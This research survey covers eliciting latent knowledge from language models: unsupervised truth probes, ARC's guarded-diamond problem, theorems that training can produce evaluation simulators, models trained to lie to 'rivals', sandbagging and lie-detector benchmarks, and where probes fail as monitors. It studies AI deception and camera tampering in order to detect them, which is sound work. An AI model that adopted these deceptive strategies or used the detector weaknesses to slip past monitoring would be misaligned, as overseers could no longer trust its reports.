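The number of truth directions affects how easily truth stands out. Suppose that in each topic *k*, the differences within pairs of true and false statements are ±(*a*·*u* + *c*·*w*ₖ), where *u* is a direction that all topics share and *w*ₖ belongs to one topic. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If we pool *K* topics of equal size, the greatest variance that truth produces along any direction is

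*a*² + *c*²/*K*.

| How the model represents truth | *a*² | *c*² | One topic | Five topics pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general direction | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A family of related directions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| A separate direction for each topic | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

We now add an unrelated distractor with a variance of 1 in every topic. Within a single topic, truth has a higher variance than the distractor in all three cases. When the five topics are pooled, the distractor has the higher variance if the truth directions are separate.

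If the model has one general truth direction, pooling data from varied topics helps, because it weakens features that belong to one topic and leaves the shared one intact. If each topic has its own direction, searching the topics separately works better, but each search then needs a bit of information about which end means "true". If the directions are different but related, pooling can find one that works across the topics, and on a new topic it will still point the right way but give a weaker signal. If the model has no belief-like state, the method will still return whichever direction varies most.

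In Vicidomini's results, pooling datasets hurt the method without labels much more than the probe trained on labels. On one collection of facts, the direction found without labels within pairs reached an AUROC of 0.792, and the labelled probe reached 0.854. Adding questions about common misconceptions lowered these to 0.638 and 0.841. The information was still present, but it no longer lay mainly along one direction.

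Pooling also doesn't help if a distractor is as widespread as truth, as the direction for ignoring "not" was. One response is to remove such features deliberately. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) puts the same input under two different instructions, such as answering "Yes" or "No" and answering "True" or "False", and subtracts one activation from the other. Directions that recur in these differences across many inputs reflect how the model has to express its answer. If the columns of a matrix *E* are those directions, perpendicular and of length 1, the method replaces a probe *w* with

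(*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, so that the new probe ignores them. Typically there are about eight such directions. Finding them requires no correct answers, only the knowledge that the instruction should not change the judgement. The procedure cannot remove a feature that stays the same under every instruction, and if the model plays the same character throughout, that character's opinion is one of those features.

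## When truth and the evaluator's opinion agree on every training example

Labels can usually separate truth from a distractor such as a professor's opinion, because the professor is sometimes wrong. But if the people who supplied the labels are right about every training question, the labels match their opinion as well as the truth and can't separate the two. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows under these conditions.

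### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences. Its core is a predictor, which takes a plan and the camera footage so far and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond. If the predictor correctly predicts that picture, it has presumably predicted the screen too.

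The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get all of these right. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

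| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that nobody could detect | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

People can label only the first two rows reliably, and the reporters agree on both.

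Better labels provide only limited help. Someone who plans a fake theft can label it correctly even if onlookers would be fooled, and AI assistants could teach the labellers more about how cameras fail. But a reporter could also simulate a better-informed person, and it would still miss any tampering that exploits facts no person has learned. Hidden cameras have a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a reporter could also predict the hidden cameras' footage and answer as a person who had seen all of it would.

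### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams. These are causal models with three kinds of variable: facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and a utility that scores the outcome. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. For an agent that checks code, let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the agent's answer, and *E* the evaluator's best guess about *Y*. The training reward depends on the truth only through the evaluator:

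*U* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

The probabilities in a diagram can change, for example when subtle bugs become more common. Each version of these probabilities is a distribution. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each one.

Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes (*o*), the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

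argmax P(*E* = *y* | *o*) ≠ argmax P(*Y* = *y* | *o*).

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes on a training distribution, every agent that is robustly capable there is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. This theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility if the agent's answer affects only the reward and no single policy is best under every distribution. These restrictions come from a result by Richens and Everitt that a sufficiently capable agent must have an accurate model of its environment. The proof needs that result because an agent with a poor model might sincerely repeat the evaluator's mistake.

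Theorem 5.2 deals with evaluators who are perfect during training. It has four conditions:

- the training reward follows the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions;
- the evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution;
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

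Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses an agent that aims to match the evaluator everywhere, and so will repeat the evaluator's errors. Matching the evaluator and telling the truth earn the same reward on the training distributions, so this agent is robustly capable there, and an indifferent training strategy could produce it.

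### A thousand questions

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code. The agent then judges 1,000 harder pieces, 100 of which the engineer would misjudge. Assume the agent can always work out the right answer. The table compares an honest agent with an evaluation simulator.

| | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward if the engineer makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
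| Training reward if the engineer makes 20 predictable mistakes | 980 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers on the harder code | 1,000 | 900 |
| Answers on the harder code that the engineer would mark correct | 900 | 1,000 |

The training rewards are equal if the engineer is perfect, as in Theorem 5.2, but the simulator gets more reward if the engineer makes 20 predictable mistakes, as in Theorem 5.1.

More labels of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, and neither would a test on held-out code that the engineer can judge. If the engineer also marked the harder code, the simulator would score higher than the honest agent. Other agents could agree with the engineer on any subset of the 100 disputed pieces, so 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers fit the training labels perfectly.

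The example works only if the harder code differs in kind from the training code. If the engineer misjudged a random 10% of all code, the chance of labelling 1,000 pieces without a mistake would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. In practice, training data usually differs in kind from harder cases because developers choose training questions that people can answer.

### What the premises leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that a dishonest outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Its conclusion follows largely from the indifference condition. If training could produce any capable agent, and some capable agents are dishonest, then it could produce a dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as ruling out any strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and is guaranteed to produce honesty. But a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. Ordinary training scores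 only a network's outputs, yet the network's design, starting weights and earlier training all favour some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues' theorem about unlabelled data also leaves open the possibility that such inductive biases help. Developers can't currently tell whether a network's biases favour honesty, so they can't guarantee an honest agent, though they may still get one.

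Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion, but it covers only agents that earn the maximum reward. It doesn't apply to the honest agent that earned 980 out of 1,000, and real training often ends before agents reach the maximum. Experiments in which strong models learn from weaker models' labels are consistent with this. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that the strong models can outperform their teachers, but that recent theory suggests they inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows correction.

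Both theorems also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the world. Christiano and colleagues worry that a predictor with very unfamiliar concepts would violate this assumption, and Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it's then unclear what an honest answer would be.

Some evidence suggests that models learn about their evaluators. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader wanted without special prompting. This makes evaluation simulators more plausible, but it does not show how often a model gives the grader's answer when it believes a different one.

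### Simpler and faster reporters

If the labels fit both a human simulator and a direct translator, developers could penalise complexity in the reporter in the hope of getting the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret evidence, while the translator only has to locate the answer within the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator's complexity depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents atoms or fields, the translator needs more steps to find the diamond, whereas the simulator still needs only the video and a model of people. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each reporter's loss is its number of wrong answers in training plus a tenth of its complexity, and training selects the reporter with the lowest loss.

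| Reporter | Complexity | Cost with perfect labels | Cost with 20 predictable label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator for a simple predictor | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Translator for an elaborate predictor | 600 | 60 | 80 |
| Human simulator | 500 | 50 | 50 |

With the simple predictor, the penalty favours the translator even when a few labels are systematically wrong, so a preference for simplicity can outweigh those errors. But with the elaborate predictor, the penalty favours the simulator even when every label is right.

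Other preferences face similar counterexamples. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and how each could fail. The table lists one of these alongside three ideas from the original report.

| Preference | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Less computation | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Reading a vast predictor may take longer than imitating a person |
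| Reading only early steps of the prediction | The predictor works out that the thief takes the diamond before it works out the final video | If the thief fixes the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Working with only one predictor | The translator depends on how this predictor stores facts, while the simulator needs only the video | A simulator could check which predictor it is reading and give nonsense answers for all others |
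| Answers that change gradually | As a thief puts up the screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera can no longer catch it | A predictor that stores facts as sentences can reverse one by adding "not", so the translator's answers may jump too |

Christiano and colleagues found the computation penalty more promising than the complexity penalty, because some inference problems are so hard that reusing the predictor's work would save a lot of computation. They could not rule out a set of training questions that exploits this. All of these counterexamples describe things that could happen, because the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works however training shapes the network, which is a higher standard than usually working. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

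These arguments assume that the reporter must itself compute what people would say. But a language model has learned from human text and has probably already computed this. If the model represents truth and popular opinion along one direction each, a linear probe for either has the same number of parameters and takes the same time to run, so a preference for simplicity or speed does not favor either probe.

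### Truth probes can inherit the ambiguity

The wording of Friedl and colleagues' summary doesn't cover methods that read activations, because these use more than behaviour, and they suggest using such methods to give feedback during training. But reading activations doesn't help if the labels used to fit the probe come from cases where truth and the evaluator's opinion agree. The reporter in the vault example already reads the predictor's internal calculations, and it can still turn out to be a human simulator.

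*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this happening to probes in a simple game. The prompt tells a model whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be detecting either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

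One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. At its final layer, the probe fitted on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on labelled conversations of both kinds reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the truth. That probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

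Probes fitted on allies do not always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was only prompted to deceive rivals, two probes fitted under different prompts were both perfect on new ally conversations, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. In the models with reversed scores that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, probes fitted on allies also ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers. Without labels for rival conversations, nobody could have known which probe or layer to trust.

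The flag's value appears in the prompt, so even a perfect probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model has to infer the value by comparing two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was reading something the model had computed. But no model learned to deceive reliably in that version. The lying model also showed little sign of using the direction the better probe found. Adding that direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. Fitting on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have if they have never caught the model lying.

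### Training under several evaluators

Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues propose adding a description of the evaluator to every training example, then giving the trained model a description of a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model will learn how answers depend on the evaluator and extend the pattern to an ideal one.

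They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on political writing slanted in four ways, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a label for each slant. Given the new label "unbiased", the model treated opposing requests even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model did so 82.0% of the time, though it refused more often. The labels thus reversed a little under half of the drop caused by training on slanted writing.

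In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned *s*, which was between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which rose with *s* from 33% to 100%. With a label of 0%, which training never included, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not show the effect.

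The arithmetic experiment is easier than eliciting latent knowledge. For every label below 67%, *s* is less than 1, so rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it. About half of the training examples therefore rewarded the truth even when the user was wrong, and the model could identify that half from the labels. In the vault scenario, no evaluator in training could recognise a perfectly hidden theft, so no example would reward reporting one.

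The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize proposals. Developers would train a model on labels from increasingly careful evaluators, each with a higher number than the last, and then ask for the answer under a much higher number. The model might learn what an evaluator with that number would say, but that evaluator might still miss some tampering. Or the model might learn how the developers produce labels. It would then take a number they could never have used as a sign of a mistake in the data, and its answer could be arbitrary. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might discount an implausible description of its evaluator. They expect it to take the description at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain.

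### Whether an efficient test exists

All of these proposals assume that some practical computation can tell a safe diamond from a convincing fake. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the possibility that none can, even with access to every step of the predictor's calculation.

Its analogy comes from testing for prime numbers. Fermat's test picks a number *a* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes, and almost every other number fails for most values of *a*. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *a*. Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for a different reason than primes do. Someone who knew only Fermat's test and searched for a "prime" with some rare extra property might keep finding Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a system that searches for plans after which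 the camera shows a diamond might find plans that tamper with the camera.

Better tests can distinguish primes from the composite numbers that pass Fermat's test. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves the remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves the remainder 1. If *n* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 have squares that leave the remainder 1 when divided by *n*, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they had efficient tests without such exceptions, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive those tests from Fermat's. Similarly, training might produce a predictor that handles both real and faked diamonds without producing anything that can distinguish them.

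The author knows of no case where two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no efficient test can tell them apart, but he puts only about a 20% chance on a general theorem that such a test always exists and is strong enough to rule out tampering. Without a test, rewarding honest answers would not help, because training could not find a reporter able to give them. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. One remaining option is to make the cameras so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier, though the author finds it frightening to depend on that when the most capable systems would tamper if they could.

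## How much labelling is enough to choose a concept and to check it

If truth and the evaluator's opinion agree on every training example, labels for those examples cannot distinguish them. A few labels might still be enough if an unsupervised search first narrows the candidates to a short list and people can label some questions on which the remaining candidates disagree.

### A short list and a few bits

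In explaining the idea behind CCS, Burns argued that a language model probably represents only a few features that behave like truth. Representing whether an answer is true, or whether people would believe it, helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it seldom helps unless the prompt mentions him. One could therefore run CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a consistent feature uncorrelated with those already found, until there are no more to find. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information would then be enough to identify the model's own belief. He didn't think that needing even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be very different.

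Truth and popular opinion are correlated, which is a weakness for the search. If the first run finds popular opinion and the second run's result must be uncorrelated with it, the second run can return only the part of truth that popular opinion doesn't predict.

Burns also suggested a way to supply the last bit without labels. On questions too hard for people, a feature that represents human opinion should stay near 50%, while a more knowledgeable model's belief should be confidently "true" or "false". This helps when people recognise that they don't know the answer, but not when they are confident and wrong, as educated people were about the aether in 1870. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of knowledge, since the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested spread their scores almost as widely for political opinions as for mathematical claims.

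Suppose the search nonetheless works and leaves *M* candidate probes. Someone labels *n* questions, drawn at random from the questions of interest, and keeps the candidate that gets the most right. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For one candidate, the probability that its measured accuracy is off by ε/2 or more is at most 2exp(−*n*ε²/2). Adding this up over all the candidates, a step called the union bound, gives at most 2*M* exp(−*n*ε²/2). If we accept a risk of δ, we need

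*n* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2*M*/δ).

If each candidate's accuracy on the sample is less than ε/2 from its true accuracy, a candidate whose true accuracy is at least ε higher than every other candidate's will also have the highest accuracy on the sample.

| Candidates | Lead of the best candidate | Labels needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 335 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 532 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 5,348 |

Burns was therefore right that the length of the list matters little. Having about 50 times as many candidates raises the number of labels needed by less than 60%, whereas cutting the lead to a quarter of its size multiplies that number by 16.

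The formula covers the worst case. If the right candidate never errs and each of the other 19 errs on at least 20% of questions, 27 labels are enough. Each wrong candidate has a probability of at most 0.8²⁷ of answering all 27 questions correctly, so the chance that any of the 19 does is less than 5%. Choosing which questions to label helps even more. Running all the candidates shows where they disagree without using any labels. If each labelled question then splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, five labels reduce 20 candidates to one.

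No number of labels can distinguish two candidates, such as an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator, if they give the same answer to every question that people can label. They are equally accurate on those questions, so the required number of labels in the formula is infinite.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes detectors that learned the wrong concept in a way that was easy to overlook. They were meant to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, but had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. They caught 89% of the deceptive texts in an evaluation that mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. A few labelled texts of both kinds from one model would have exposed the problem, while more labels from the original mixture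 might never have done so.

### Learning a concept from several collections

A person can supply collections of text that differ in the target concept instead of labelling answers one by one. These collections play much the same role as auxiliary variables in nonlinear ICA. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) works out how many collections are needed.

They assume that each text *x* comes from a hidden vector *z* through a smooth, one-to-one function, *x* = *f*(*z*). The simplest kind of concept, which they call an atom, is a direction *a* in the hidden space, and a text's value for it is *a*·*z*. A concept such as "small and dark red" combines several atoms. There is one ordinary collection of texts, with density *p*(*z*), and there are others that someone has filtered, imperfectly, for texts whose value is near some number *b*. A filtered collection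 has a density proportional to

*p*(*z*) exp(−(*b* − *a*·*z*)²/(2σ²)),

where σ measures how imprecise the filter is.

Take truth as the only concept, and write *s* = *a*·*z* for a statement's truth score. Filter one collection for a score of 1 and another for a score of −1, with σ = 1. The logarithm of the ratio between their densities is, apart from a constant,

−(1 − *s*)²/2 + (−1 − *s*)²/2 = 2*s*.

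The ordinary density *p* cancels, however complicated it is and however strongly truth and popularity are correlated in it. A good enough classifier trained to tell the two collections apart therefore recovers the truth score, up to scale and a shift. Nobody has to judge the test statements, but the collection each training statement came from is a noisy label for it.

The main theorem covers *n* atoms. With unlimited data, it recovers all of them up to order, scale and a shift, under these conditions:

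- no atom is a linear combination of the others;
- the errors in the filtering are Gaussian;
- the filtered collections vary enough in which atoms they select for and in the values they select;
- for any two atoms, some collection selects for the first and not the second.

This takes at least *n* + 2 collections, including the ordinary one, and that number is typically enough. The researcher doesn't need to know which collection selects for which atoms.

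Most guarantees for recovering every hidden factor require at least as many settings as there are factors. With 1,000 factors and only five concepts of interest, that means about 1,000 settings, while Rajendran and colleagues need seven. Fewer settings are enough because of the same cancellation as in the example. Anything that no filter selects for has the same effect on every collection's density, so it drops out of the comparison and the theorem does not identify it. In simulations with two to four concepts, the values their method recovered had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

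Truth is hard to filter for. If people sort statements by whether they believe them, they are filtering for popular opinion, and the concept recovered under the theorem will be popular opinion. If every filter for truth also selects for popularity, the last condition fails.

Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to try to make LLaMA 7B more truthful. They assumed that the model already represents truth linearly, and used labelled pairs of true and false answers. An earlier technique subtracts the activation for each false answer from the activation for the true one, then adds the average difference to the model's activations as it runs. They argue that averaging over varied pairs cancels everything except truth. Their version gives more weight to pairs that resemble the question being asked. The table shows the model's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA.

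| What they added to the activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% |
| A random direction | 25.8% |
| The CCS direction | 26.2% |
| The direction of a labelled probe | 27.0% |
| The average difference | 28.8% |
| The weighted difference | 29.5% |

The gains are small, and the weighted version changed the model's predictions the most. Popularity cancels out in the average only if the true answers are about as popular as the false ones, but TruthfulQA is full of false answers that many people believe. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because it uses labelled pairs rather than filtered collections.

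### Easy labels and hard questions

People can usually label easy questions, so it matters whether a probe fitted to easy questions still tracks the truth on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model with Bob in the prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these models from eight base models of at most 12 billion parameters each.

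A probe for the right answer and a probe for whatever the model is about to say fit Alice's examples equally well, but they differ on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They compared these with two reference probes, one that learned Bob's answers (average AUROC 0.53) and one that learned the right answers in Alice's contexts (0.87). The table shows how much of the gap between those two scores each method closed.

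| Method, using contrast pairs | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The labelled probe closed 89% of the gap when the questions were not harder than those in training, which is encouraging for easy labels. Including questions nobody can label made the unsupervised methods much worse here. This undermines one of the main reasons for using them, which is that they can learn from such questions.

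The advantage of CCS and PCA was different. They rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their accuracy on easy questions predicted their accuracy on hard ones well. Labelled probes at later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using the earliest layer where a probe was almost as accurate on the training distribution as at its best layer. This rule requires no labels for hard questions. However, the models were well suited to probing because they had been fine-tuned to answer correctly whenever Alice appeared, and nobody could train a model that way on questions beyond human ability.

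More recent studies have trained models to answer questions instead of fitting probes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler instances of a set of tasks. Every training method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder instances. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. For every model family and size it covered, training on one level helped less the further the test level was from it. Labels on easy questions can therefore help with harder ones, but success one level up is weak evidence about questions far beyond any that people can answer. The levels were also based on estimates of how hard the questions are for models, and the questions that models find hard may not be the ones that people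 get wrong.

### What counts as a lie in the test set

To check with 95% confidence that a chosen probe errs on fewer than 1% of questions of some kind, one has to label 299 random questions of that kind and find that the probe makes no errors on them. A probe that erred on 1% of such questions would get all 299 right with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05. If the probe is for honesty, each label has to record whether the model believed what it said.

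Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven data sets. It infers a model's belief from what the model consistently answers when it has no reason to lie. A *Literature Review* of the benchmark explains that the lies differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions perform close to chance on most of the data sets when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of ordinary answers. They also tried six detectors of their own, with thresholds that flagged 1% of each data set's honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of a model's lies.

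A high score on one data set can also be misleading. In the data set about hazardous questions, nearly every lie is a false denial of knowledge. For Llama 3.3 70B, a test that checks whether a reply denies knowledge detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how the number of labels affects probe performance on this benchmark. They trained small probes on one kind of lie, in which a prompt instructs the model to deceive. With activations from a single layer, 100 labelled transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.92, and 3,000 raised it to 0.98. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average was only 0.67, even with 3,000 transcripts and access to every layer they used. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more labels slightly reduced performance on these new kinds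 of lie while continuing to improve it on the original kind. They suggest that the extra data fits the probe more closely to features of the original kind, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the track that allowed access to activations scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

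### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Some tests use models that researchers have fine-tuned to lie. In June 2026, Cooney and two co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that such models may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. The three researchers surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

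They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using seven designs and two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. In one design, the model believes that the user is a woman. When she asks for a French translation of a sentence about herself, the model reasons that she is female and uses the feminine forms. When she asks whether it thinks she is male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested two of the three families of models on new tasks where the belief was relevant. The models with beliefs about gender acted on those beliefs in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one.

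The table covers three of the four detectors that Cooney and co-authors tested. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
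| Did-You-Lie probe | The activation when the model answers a question about whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. But the three detectors in the table did much worse on the models trained to lie. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on those models, so part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds. The kind of lie also mattered. When the researchers prompted an ordinary model, without any fine-tuning, to hide a belief about gender, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 but the other two detectors did poorly.

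The judge reached 0.82 on the trained liars. It would probably score lower in general use, because it reads the model's reasoning and the researchers had selected transcripts in which that reasoning reveals the model's belief. They acknowledge that the test is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Such a test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

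Probes can be useful monitors when labels are plentiful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods on up to 152,980 examples, far more supervision than a few bits. On SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, the probes did better than competing monitors for two of the three largest models, but every probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Anthropic notes that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, so even a perfect lie detector would not catch everything a model conceals.

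### Checks that need no labels

Comparing two probes can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If they disagree on 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 15%. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, since both could be tracking popular opinion. Jayabahu's two probes that were perfect on conversations with allies ranked the conversations with rivals in nearly opposite orders. Comparing them would have revealed this conflict without labels, but not which probe to trust.

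It's better to compare prompts using one fixed probe. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each of 14 prompts, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted on a separate prompt had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. Someone who saw only the first results might have concluded that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth.

Intervening on a direction also requires no labels, but the direction with the largest effect on the model's answers may not be the one that best detects the truth. In one model prompted to deceive rivals, Jayabahu compared a direction fitted on allies alone with one fitted on both allies and rivals. The direction fitted on both detected the truth better but had less effect on the answers. When the flag was 1, adding it at varying strengths moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%, while adding the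 allies-only direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

Researchers can also plant a distractor, such as a professor's opinion chosen at random for each question. They know which answer the professor endorsed even if they don't know the right one, so they can count how often a method agrees with the professor. A method unaffected by the opinion will agree about half the time, and one that agrees 90% of the time has found the wrong concept. Passing this test rules out only the planted feature. The test can't rule out popular opinion in the same way, because researchers can't randomly assign what most people believe.
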